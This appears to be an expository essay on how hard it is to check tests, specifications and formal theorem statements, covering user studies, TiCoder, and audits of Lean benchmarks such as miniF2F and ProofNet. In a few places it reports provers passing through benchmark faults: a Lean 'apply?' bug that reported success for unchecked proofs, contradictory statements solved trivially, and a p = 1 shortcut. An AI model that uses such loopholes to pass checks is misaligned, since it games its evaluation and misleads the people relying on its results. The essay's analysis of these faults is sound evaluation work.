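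Twenty-three engineers, each working in a programming language they used professionally, spent 404 hours assessing the 200 tasks these searches had flagged. They almost never changed a test, but if the instructions left out something the tests required, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the repair was kept only if that solution passed the tests. After the instructions for the folder task mentioned dropping ".app", all five AI systems that tried it succeeded, where none had before. The best system solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, although models may have memorized some of the solutions during training.

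### Who knows the right output?

Every test needs an input and some way of recognising the right output. Software researchers call the second part a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define its two possible faults by comparison with an imaginary oracle *G* that is always right. If *D* is the real oracle and *a* is something the program does, then

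*D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*), and complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*).

A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete one accepts all correct behaviour. The Django test is unsound if numeric passwords matter, and the pylint test is incomplete. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle can't in general be both.

In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that some programs cannot be tested in the ordinary way because nobody knows what their output should be. Often people wrote the program because they didn't know the answer. An engineer who simulates how a new bridge will sway in the wind has no list of correct answers to compare with the result.

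A non-programmer who commissions tests can help write them. The head of a hospital's payroll office, for example, may need software to calculate overtime. She can't write test code, but she knows what a nurse should earn for a 43-hour week that includes a public holiday, and the programmer probably doesn't. The programmer knows which inputs tend to cause trouble, such as a shift that runs past midnight or a week with no hours. If the programmer supplies these cases and she supplies the correct pay for each, they can write a good test suite together. Some of the best tests in SWE-bench work this way, repeating the example from a user's report.

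Computers can do part of the programmer's work in writing tests. Barr and colleagues describe nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically, with much less progress on judging the outputs. When no specification or earlier version of the program is available, a person has to decide which outputs are correct.

Metamorphic testing checks how outputs should relate to one another, which a person may know even without being able to name the right output. For a function that finds the median, shuffling the list should leave the result unchanged, and adding 10 to every number should raise it by 10. The faulty function that returns the larger of two middle values passes both checks. It fails a third check, that reversing the sign of every number should reverse the sign of the median. For 1, 2, 3 and 4 it gives 3, but for −1, −2, −3 and −4 it gives −2 rather than −3. The tester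 doesn't need to know the correct median, but does need to think of the less obvious relation that exposes the fault.

### Having AI write the tests

AI systems can now write tests in large numbers, but the payroll manager may still need a programmer. Yu and colleagues' procedure included a step for finding and loosening tests that were too closely tied to the developer's repair. They then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests were still too strict in 53 of them.

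Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, explain why these tests are hard to check. If a model writes a test from the task description alone, the test may expect the wrong output, and nothing confirms that it is right. If the model works from the developer's solution, the test may penalise other solutions for harmless differences. Yao and colleagues had a model write tests from the description and kept only those that the developer's solution passed. A second model then removed any test that required something the description didn't ask for. They applied this method to 4,487 successful attempts on five coding benchmarks and rejected 34.4 percent of them.

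This check requires the developer's solution, and the payroll manager has no equivalent because she is still commissioning her overtime software. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limit.

Running code can prove that a test rejects a particular patch, but whether the patch was a reasonable answer to the task description is a matter of judgment. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks used to train AI systems, in which models had to demonstrate every suspected fault by running code. The models also judged whether the patches were reasonable. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI-written tests can tell correct patches from incorrect ones, similarly used a language model to help select tasks with trustworthy official tests.

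The manager could use the blind check that Dan and colleagues used on their repairs. She would give one AI system her description and ask for tests, and give another the same description and ask for the software. Wherever the software failed a test, she would have a specific case to decide, such as whether a nurse whose shift starts at 10 p.m. on the eve of a holiday earns the holiday rate for the whole shift. She could decide without reading any code if someone showed her the case as a pay slip. Researchers have tested how well users confirm proposed tests. The check fails when both systems make the same wrong assumption. If her hospital pays the holiday rate for the whole shift and both systems apply it only after midnight, every test will pass and she won't learn of the mistake until a nurse complains.

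## Experiments on whether people can check a specification

In the studies below, researchers gave people a specification, meaning a precise statement of what a program or robot must do, and knew beforehand whether it was correct. This let them count the faults that people missed, whereas real disputes reveal only the faults that somebody eventually found. The hospital payroll manager would face the same task as the participants if an AI drafted tests for her overtime software, because she would have to say whether the draft matched what she wanted.

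### Judging a robot's rules

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults on a game of capture the flag. A blue robot had to reach a flag on a grid and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They had to say whether every route that obeyed the specification would win the game. For example, a specification that required the robot to reach the flag but not to bring it home would be invalid, because the robot could obey it and still lose.

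Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and 49 of the 62 were unfamiliar with formal methods, the field that uses such notations. Each person labeled each of 30 specifications as valid, invalid because no route could satisfy it, or invalid because blue could lose. They were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

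Participants tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. Someone with this habit would tend to approve draft resolution criteria that allow false acceptances. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning route.

Formal notation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with the score (0.28), but the 13 people who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

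Making people try out routes before they answer might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this on 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. One of these groups also learned immediately whether each route obeyed the specification. A control group simply answered. Accuracy was 67 percent with feedback, 66 percent without it and 62 percent in the control group, but the differences were not significant. Because there were only two possible answers this time, guessing would have scored 50 percent, so these results don't show an improvement on the earlier 45 percent.

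Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Without feedback, 34 percent of the routes broke the specification. When a specification was faulty, routes that obeyed it came with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because people had found three ways for the robot to win and missed the way it could lose. One participant described a more promising method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

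### What people think "until" means

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic, a related notation in which time moves in steps. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew something about the subject, noticed it.

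A formula from a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), *Eventually, Understanding*, shows how easily this can happen:

```
not(cookie) until homework-done
```

The formula is true if the child does the homework at some step (`homework-done`) and eats no cookie at any earlier step (`not(cookie)`). The homework must therefore get done eventually. People commonly miss this requirement and read "until" as a parent might mean it, so that a child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie has obeyed. Another misreading is that the child must eat a cookie at the very step when the homework is done, on the assumption that "no cookie" has to end there.

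| What happens | Actual meaning | Misreading: homework optional | Misreading: cookie compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No homework and no cookie, forever | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Homework at step 3, never a cookie | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Homework and first cookie both at step 3 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Cookie at step 1, homework at step 2 | Violated | Violated | Violated |

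The actual meaning and the common misreading give different results in the top row. If a parent wrote the formula with the everyday meaning in mind, a computer would count a week with neither homework nor cookies as a violation, which would be a false rejection. Someone who tried only the bottom two rows would not discover the misunderstanding.

Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys. They used the first, with 90 students, to collect likely misconceptions, and used the others to check for these among 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 more students. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 wrongly treated the second event in an "until" formula as optional. Two of the researchers did too, although each researcher saw only some of the questions.

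Writing formulas was harder than reading them. When participants translated formulas into English, the group of 57 students got 23 percent wrong, the researchers 15 percent and the group of 11 students 24 percent. When they translated English into formulas, the error rates were 47, 28 and 47 percent, respectively. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". Without it, the formula `Red => eventually(Blue)` applies only to the first step, so if the red light first comes on at step 2, the blue light never has to follow. Researchers had trouble with the sentence "The Red light is on in exactly one state". Some wrote a formula requiring the red light to come on and then stay off, which also accepts a light that comes on several times before it stays off.

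A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, compared three tasks: deciding whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula, describing the formula in English, and writing a formula from an English sentence. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging one sequence | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
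|---|---|---|---|
| 24 researchers, mostly at a symposium on the logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 22 students at a UK university, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students at the same university, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 31 beginners at a US university, before a lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the same US course, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between some groups, so the rows are not directly comparable. But within every group, participants made the fewest errors when judging one sequence and the most when writing a formula.

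Guessing may explain part of this pattern, because judging a sequence is a yes-or-no question. If everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed at random, the share of guessed answers would be twice the error rate. That would be 54 percent for the beginners before the lecture and 17 percent for the researchers, close to their error rates for describing formulas. The UK students would still have found single sequences much easier. Doubling the rate probably overcorrects, because many errors came from consistent misreadings rather than guesses.

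### Approving examples proposed by an AI

The participants in the logic studies had to understand a formula even when they judged a single sequence. A person who compares an example with what they want doesn't need to read the specification. TiCoder uses this approach for software. A programmer describes a function in English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. The programmer then looks at a test, such as a check that the function returns 0 for a particular list, and says whether it is right. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

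Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested whether people can check a specification with 15 participants who could program in Python. Each participant did three short tasks, each under a different condition. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggested short functions. In one condition they received no help. In another they first judged two proposed tests, and in the third they saw the tests' inputs and had to supply the outputs themselves.

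Participants succeeded 40 percent of the time without help and 84 percent of the time when they judged tests. When they supplied outputs, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from working without help. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs to compare, since correct answers about the tests left three or four of the five programs. Participants also said the work was less demanding with tests, and they used the examples to ask clearer questions about the task.

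One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a proposed test with the answer 0 approved it, but when participants had to supply the answer, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that wrongly proposed 3, which would match the tendency to say yes that Siu and colleagues found. Participants did reject some wrong tests. Everyone who judged a test that accepted "Hello_world" as all lowercase rejected it, though a capital letter is easier to notice than a missing zero.

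A wrong answer in TiCoder discards every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about. They also ran a larger evaluation with a simulated user who always answered correctly. One yes-or-no answer per problem raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of programming problems from 67 to 82 percent. They treat such results as an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

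### What a set of examples can miss

A single example is easier to judge than a specification because it covers only one case. To approve the robot's specification, a participant had to be right about every route it allowed, whereas they could have checked a single route by following it to the end. The payroll manager's pay slips are easier to judge for the same reason.

However, her approval of examples is weak evidence about rare cases she has not seen. If a fault affects 1 percent of pay slips and she checks 20 at random, the chance that she sees no faulty slip is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. She would need to check 299 slips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and she would still have to recognise the error.

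TiCoder reduces the work by choosing tests on which the candidate programs disagree. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score is

min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, while one that all five pass scores 0. TiCoder can discard at least two programs whatever the user answers to the first test. But if all five programs share a wrong assumption, such as the midnight start for holiday pay, a test of that case also scores 0 and TiCoder is unlikely to show it to the user. Someone who knew the hospital's pay rules would have to add the missing case.

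### Letting software do more of the work

The TiCoder project introduced its approach in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). The broader term is now intent formalization. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines it as automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. These specifications range from a few tests to a complete description from which software can generate the program. Lahiri considers checking the specification the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether it is right.

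Experts can overlook a gap that one example makes obvious. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that finds the items two lists have in common. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, and no item to appear twice in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by changing known correct outputs and looking for wrong ones that the specification still accepted. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, and anyone could say that an empty list is wrong. The method depends on someone first supplying correct outputs.

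Two studies from 2026 had people work with specifications written by AI:

- *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) gave six tasks to each of seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their specifications. Each student did half of the tasks with AI help and succeeded on 85.7 percent of those, which is 18 out of 21. The tasks came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, so somebody else had already decided what counted as right.
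- *SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, to rate specifications for 14 functions. They rated the AI's about as highly as the reference versions. The students rated how well the specifications captured each program's purpose, but the study didn't measure whether they could find a fault. Siu and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat approval as evidence of correctness.

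Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. In Amster and Baker's *claimcheck* (2026), one model translates a formal statement without seeing the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. Amster and Baker assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements to measure how well such checks work. A person could do the comparison instead. The English versions in Siu and colleagues' experiment didn't help much, but they were close to symbol-by-symbol renderings, and a fluent paraphrase might work better.

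*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that removes the need to read a specification. The software keeps a list of possible formulas and shows the user sequences of events that some of the formulas allow and others forbid. The user only says whether each sequence is acceptable. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The user rejects the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the software discards every formula that allows it. When the software compared all the remaining formulas, it found the intended one in all 36 test problems. It needed an average of about 16 answers when any sequence of events was possible.

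These answers came from a simulated user who never made a mistake. One wrong answer would remove the correct formula from the list. If a real person had an independent 5 percent chance of error on each of 16 answers, they would have a 44 percent chance (0.95¹⁶) of getting them all right. Asking again about doubtful cases would help with careless errors, but not with a case the person consistently misunderstands.

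### Who took part

Siu's and Hurley's groups recruited mainly from the general public, but the participants in the other studies were students, researchers or programmers. Lahiri describes the 15 people in the TiCoder study as professional developers, although nine were academics. Their ability to judge a test for a Python function doesn't show that a payroll manager could judge one, even if the function calculated pay.

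The tasks were also small, involving a robot on a grid, a panel of lights or a function a few lines long. The researchers told participants what was intended so that there would be a correct answer. People who write a criterion for their own use may not have decided what they want in every case. An example could help them decide, but researchers using a fixed answer would count their hesitation as an error.

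None of these experiments compared laypeople with experts in the subject of the specification. Siu and colleagues compared people who knew formal methods with people who didn't, so the groups differed in how well they knew the language, and everyone learned the same simple game. An experiment on overtime rules could compare payroll staff with laypeople, using both the full text of the rules and pay slips. If payroll staff did better only with the pay slips, the notation would be keeping them from using what they know. If they did no better than laypeople with either, knowing the subject would matter less than expected.

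Skill at finding exceptions may matter more than either kind of knowledge. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work includes looking for actions that follow a rule but defeat its purpose. They also suggest having software find such cases and show them to the person checking the specification.

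## Errors in benchmark theorem statements

Developers compare AI provers on benchmarks of mathematical problems, each stated formally in Lean for the prover to prove. Two widely used collections are miniF2F, with 488 olympiad-style problems, and ProofNet, with 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. A newer one, FormalMATH, has 5,560 problems. Language models drafted its statements, and people then reviewed them.

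Every statement in these collections is a resolution criterion, and developers used many of these statements for years before anyone checked them systematically. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems with repeats included. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, including 398 faults that the software could certify mechanically.

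### Two traps in Lean's arithmetic

Lean's operations return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. When subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another would give a negative number, Lean returns 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0.

One FormalMATH problem concerns two sets of numbers. *M* contains the values of *a*² + 1 and *N* the values of *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that *N* contains everything in *M* and something more. The Lean version looks like a direct copy:

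```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

But Lean computes *b*² − 4*b* first, and for *b* = 1, 2 or 3 the true result is negative.

| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| The same expression in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

*M* consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, *N* contains all of these and also 1. In Lean, *N* contains neither 1 nor 2. Since *M* still contains 2, *N* is now a subset of *M* instead of the reverse. The Lean statement is therefore false, and even a prover that can prove the original statement will fail.

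The division trap spoils a ProofNet exercise about the inequality

(Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ)² ≤ (Σ *j a*ⱼ²)(Σ *b*ⱼ²/*j*),

where *j* runs from 1 to *n*. The Lean version numbers the terms from 0 to *n* − 1, as programmers often do. Take *n* = 1 with both numbers equal to 1. The left side is 1. On the right, the first factor is 0 × 1 = 0 and the second is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0. The theorem now asserts that 1 ≤ 0. On paper the division by zero would have alerted any reader to the numbering mistake, but Lean accepts the statement without complaint.

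Lean discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers, which causes a related fault. One problem asks for the smallest whole number *n* such that 1/2 < *n*/9, which is 5. In Lean's natural numbers, 1/2 is 0, and *n*/9 is also 0 until *n* reaches 9. Lean would therefore reject a proof of the correct answer and accept a proof that the answer is 9.

School algebra is enough to understand all three faults. Testing one or two small numbers exposes them, provided the tester knows how Lean calculates or runs the calculation in Lean. A mathematician who had never used Lean would probably think all three statements were correct.

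### What the automatic checks can certify

When the software of Ammanamanchi and colleagues finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's conditions that the divisor isn't zero, and issues a warning if it can't. It handles subtraction similarly. It issued 1,518 warnings about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. In a sample of 55 warnings that they labelled by hand, 13 were false alarms, because the statement already ruled out the bad case in a way the software didn't detect. A theorem can be true even when the warning is justified. For example, *x*/*y* = *x* × (1/*y*) holds in Lean when *y* is zero, because both sides are then 0.

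The 398 certified faults are better established, but not all of them are false theorems. Exactly half are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a statement that a file tells Lean to accept without proof, so a prover could cite one that it should have proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example that assumes −*a*/(1 + *a*) is greater than −1 whenever *a* is greater than −1. This is true, since 1 + *a* is positive and −*a* is greater than −(1 + *a*), so the axiom may make a problem too easy but doesn't introduce a contradiction.

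Another 79 faults are counterexamples, specific values for which the theorem fails. The software also checks for theorems whose conditions nothing can satisfy. An olympiad problem in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, involves an endless word that repeats every *N* letters and has no shorter period. The Lean version required that no number below *N* be a period, but this includes 0, which Lean counts as a period of every word because shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the conditions, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a proof of a few lines could "solve" the problem without establishing anything about words. The developers have since corrected the statement, which only requires specifying that the shorter period is positive.

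### Reviews of ProofNet and miniF2F

Automatic checks find only a small share of the faults. They certified five in the original ProofNet, while *Ground False*, an audit that combined Lean, an AI judge and human review, found 104 false statements among 367. Another 100 didn't match the exercise, though they weren't false, so 204 statements, or 56 percent, were faulty. The same procedure found fault rates between 4.8 and 60.0 percent in six other benchmarks. *Ground False* attributes most of the variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark.

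A theorem statement can be true and still set the wrong task. One ProofNet exercise concerns groups, which are sets with an operation resembling multiplication. It asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require *p* to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can therefore skip the intended proof by choosing *p* = 1, because the subgroup then contains only the identity element and is always normal.

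In *ProofNet fix*, a November post on a Lean discussion forum, Poiroux (2024) estimated that more than 25 percent of the pairs in the versions of ProofNet available then were inaccurate. He had noticed this while using the benchmark in his own experiments. He posted corrections but warned that he was not an expert in Lean or Mathlib and might have introduced new mistakes. The resulting collection, ProofNet#, has one certified fault, compared with five in the original. His experience suggests that people can find many of these faults with a working knowledge of Lean and undergraduate mathematics, without being experts in either. The later estimate of 56 percent suggests that he missed some faults or that the later reviewers applied a stricter standard.

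In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared every formal statement in miniF2F with its original problem. They found discrepancies in more than half of the 488 problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Only 16 problems were unprovable, but far more were too easy. For example, a 1983 olympiad problem requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds, but the Lean version left out the second part. In many multiple-choice problems, the Lean statement included the answer, so the prover only had to confirm it.

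Ospanov and colleagues published the repaired collection as miniF2F-v2, with a formal proof of every theorem. The proofs are a strong safeguard against false statements, but they don't prevent statements that are too easy. However, software by Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified eight faults, including three counterexamples, in each of the two editions of miniF2F-v2. A theorem with a valid proof can't have a counterexample, so either the two groups examined different releases or one of them made a mistake.

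### An auditor's mistake about infinite dimensions

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main illustration of a missing condition is an exercise from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook. It concerns a linear map *T* from a vector space *V* to another space *W*. The null space of *T* is the set of vectors that *T* sends to zero. The exercise is to prove that if *V* is finite-dimensional, it has a subspace *U* that shares only the zero vector with the null space and on which *T* takes all its values. ProofNet's Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". According to the audit, the theorem can fail without this condition.

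It doesn't fail. Let *K* be the null space, and choose *U* to be a complement of *K*, which means that *U* and *K* share only the zero vector and that every *v* in *V* is a sum *k* + *u* with *k* in *K* and *u* in *U*. Then

*T*(*v*) = *T*(*k*) + *T*(*u*) = 0 + *T*(*u*) = *T*(*u*),

so every value of *T* is a value on *U*. The argument uses the dimension of *V* only if complements exist only in finite dimensions, and they always exist. Mathlib contains the theorem under the name `Submodule.exists_isCompl`. As LeanSearch's *Mathlib.LinearAlgebra.Basis.VectorSpace* shows, it covers every subspace of every vector space over a field, with no condition on dimension. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms. In finite dimensions a student can avoid it, which may be why the textbook included the condition.

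The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than Axler's exercise. A strict reviewer could still object that it differs from the text, but it is no easier to prove, because any proof of it also proves the exercise.

The same paper makes the reverse mistake in its instructions to AI auditors, which present the Lean version of another Axler exercise as an example with all the necessary hypotheses. The exercise says that a subspace *U* is the whole of *V* exactly when zero is the only vector perpendicular to all of *U*. The Lean version has no condition on dimension, and without one the statement can be false. In one counterexample, *V* is the space of infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, and *U* is the subspace of those with only finitely many nonzero entries. A sequence perpendicular to all of *U* must be zero in every position, because *U* contains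 the sequence with a single 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. Yet *U* is not all of *V*, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... belongs to *V* but not to *U*.

Anyone who compares the two texts can see that a condition is missing from a formal statement, but deciding whether the omission matters requires mathematics. These auditors, who work on Lean professionally, twice relied on judgment and were wrong. A short proof settles the first case and a counterexample settles the second. The mistakes don't affect the theorems that the software certified as false, because it produced that kind of evidence for each one. They do affect how much weight to give an audit's verdict without such evidence, including human reviewers' verdicts that a statement is unfaithful.

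### Faults that lower scores

No prover can prove a false statement, so false statements make a benchmark harder without testing a prover's ability. If 104 of 367 ProofNet statements are false, a perfect prover would score at most 263 out of 367, or 72 percent. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Both are small models from 2025, so the gain reflects their limits more than the damage the faults did.

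Statements that are too easy raise scores, and both effects can occur in the same collection, as in the results that Ospanov and colleagues report for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 244 test problems of miniF2F. The last two rows are their percentages converted into numbers of problems, assuming that the groups don't overlap.

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before repair | Solved after repair |
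|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| None of these | 146 | 106 | 105 |
| All test problems | 244 | 179 | 166 |

The total fell by 13, including a loss of 17 on the simplified problems and a gain of five on the unprovable ones. Weaker provers lost much more. Goedel-Prover-SFT, an older model, went from 33 to 13 on the excessively simplified group. Correcting the statements therefore changes the gaps between provers as well as their scores.

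In the forum discussion that Poiroux started, Jason Rute suggested allowing provers to disprove statements. This would make false statements less harmful, because a disproof would count as a success for the prover and the benchmark's developers would learn from it that something was wrong with their criterion. Allowing disproofs wouldn't help with a statement that is true but too easy, since its proof would look like any other success.

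Some claimed proofs have also relied on faults in Lean itself. In versions before 4.20, a command called `apply?` could, in combination with another error, make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had not checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. It was fixed in a later version of Lean, and correcting the theorem statements would not have helped.

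### Language models as auditors

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the faults that their software can't detect. They gave the models 92 problems whose faults they already knew and asked about six kinds of error in each, or 552 questions in all. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, caught 91 percent of the errors (recall), but only 24 percent of the errors it reported were real (precision). Combined with its overall accuracy of 54.6 percent, these figures imply about 320 reports for roughly 84 real errors. A Lean expert could check all 320, but someone who used the model because they couldn't read Lean would have no way to tell which 77 or so were right.

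This low precision comes partly from the scoring. A model that noticed a real fault but assigned it to the wrong category got no credit and was counted as raising a false alarm. However, the researchers picked these problems from places where people had reported errors. In a cleaner collection with fewer real faults, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Newer models are much better auditors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 recent research papers. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields with experience of Lean, reviewed each statement in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the statements, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the models found that the published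 theorem was false without an assumption the paper had left out. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log *ℓ*. The bound fails when *ℓ* is 1, because log *ℓ* is then 0, so the theorem needs *ℓ* to be at least 2.

Of the 50 statements, 11 were faulty even though experts who knew both the mathematics and Lean had written, reviewed and approved them. The AI auditors' instructions suggested trying special cases and looking for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs, which give a human reviewer something definite to check. Browning and colleagues reviewed every finding themselves before changing anything. They don't give a false-alarm rate, so their results can't show how useful the audit would be to someone who couldn't do that review.

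The team also had to ask some of the papers' authors what they meant. Specialists leave out conventions that their colleagues take for granted, such as which of several definitions of a "solution" to a differential equation they are using.

### Translating problems into Lean with AI

A person who can't write Lean can ask an AI system to translate a problem into Lean and prove it. In *From 2.8% to 100%* (January 2026), the researcher Igor Rivin reported that a prover called Aristotle had produced complete proofs for all 80 problems he had submitted from *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*, a classic collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő, correcting errors in the Lean statements along the way. In *From 67% to 97%* (March 2026), he reported that Aristotle had proved 97.6 percent of 823 problems from the same collection. Only 67.3 percent of the Lean statements were correct, so at least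 30 percent of the problems had ended in a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

In one of his examples, the problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units in exactly one way, if weights may go on both pans. Aristotle proved that there is a way but omitted the claim that there is only one. Someone who saw a proof certified by Lean and a title about weights would have little reason to suspect the omission.

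Rivin's figures are an informal report, and he was also promoting his own translation tool, for which he gives 97.4 percent. He doesn't say who judged the statements. In a smaller test he posted three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), another AI, Claude Opus 4.6, judged them. Of the 317 problems in that test, 64 had corrupted text, often because the scanned problem and solution didn't belong together. If the larger set had similar defects, they may have caused some of the wrong theorems. The two tests also seem to have treated missing answers differently. GPT-5.4 scored 38.3 percent in the smaller test, which counted failures to return an answer as errors, but 85 of the 100 answers it did return were correct, which matches the 85.2 percent in the larger report.

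In the smaller test, AI translators made the same kinds of errors that appear in the benchmarks. All seven models failed on a problem about sequences that spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The most common mistake was to use whole-number division when dividing the number of terms in a subinterval by the total number of terms. If three of the first ten terms fall in a subinterval, the proportion should be 0.3, but Lean calculates 0.

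### AI judges of AI translations

Developers usually measure translation accuracy with another language model. One method is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original problem, as claimcheck does. By this measure, the translator Herald succeeded on about 97 percent of miniF2F. Ospanov and colleagues found that people who knew Lean judged about 66 percent of its translations correct. A second translator, Kimina, scored about 98 percent with the AI judge and about 89 percent with the human reviewers.

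Both translators had made up to 128 attempts at each problem, which gives an AI judge many chances to err. If a judge wrongly approves 3 percent of bad translations, independently each time, the chance that it approves at least one of 128 bad attempts is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98 percent. When the translators made a single attempt, the AI judge was usually stricter than the people. It approved 59 percent of Kimina's translations of the original test problems, while the people approved 88 percent. An AI judge may therefore be fairly strict about a single translation and still be a poor way to choose among a hundred.

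Later results are better but still show a substantial error rate. *FormalEvolve* (2026) manually reviewed ProofNet translations that an AI judge had approved, 50 from each of three methods. It judged 42 or 43 of each 50 to be faithful, so about 15 percent of the approvals were wrong.

Another option is to compare a new translation with a formal statement that people already trust. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemantEq* why it isn't enough to check that each statement implies the other. For example, "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" can both be proved in Mathlib. Since both are true, each logically implies the other, and a prover can confirm this without using any connection between them. A better prover will therefore classify more unrelated pairs as equivalent.

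Li and colleagues instead require a chain of small steps from each statement to the other, such as rearranging the logic or applying an equation from Mathlib. Their software then checks that a proof uses the statement it starts from. It accepted none of 104 pairs that differed in meaning and, with the best of four prompts, accepted 330 of 407 pairs that matched. A rejection doesn't prove that two statements differ, so a person would need to check the remaining 77.

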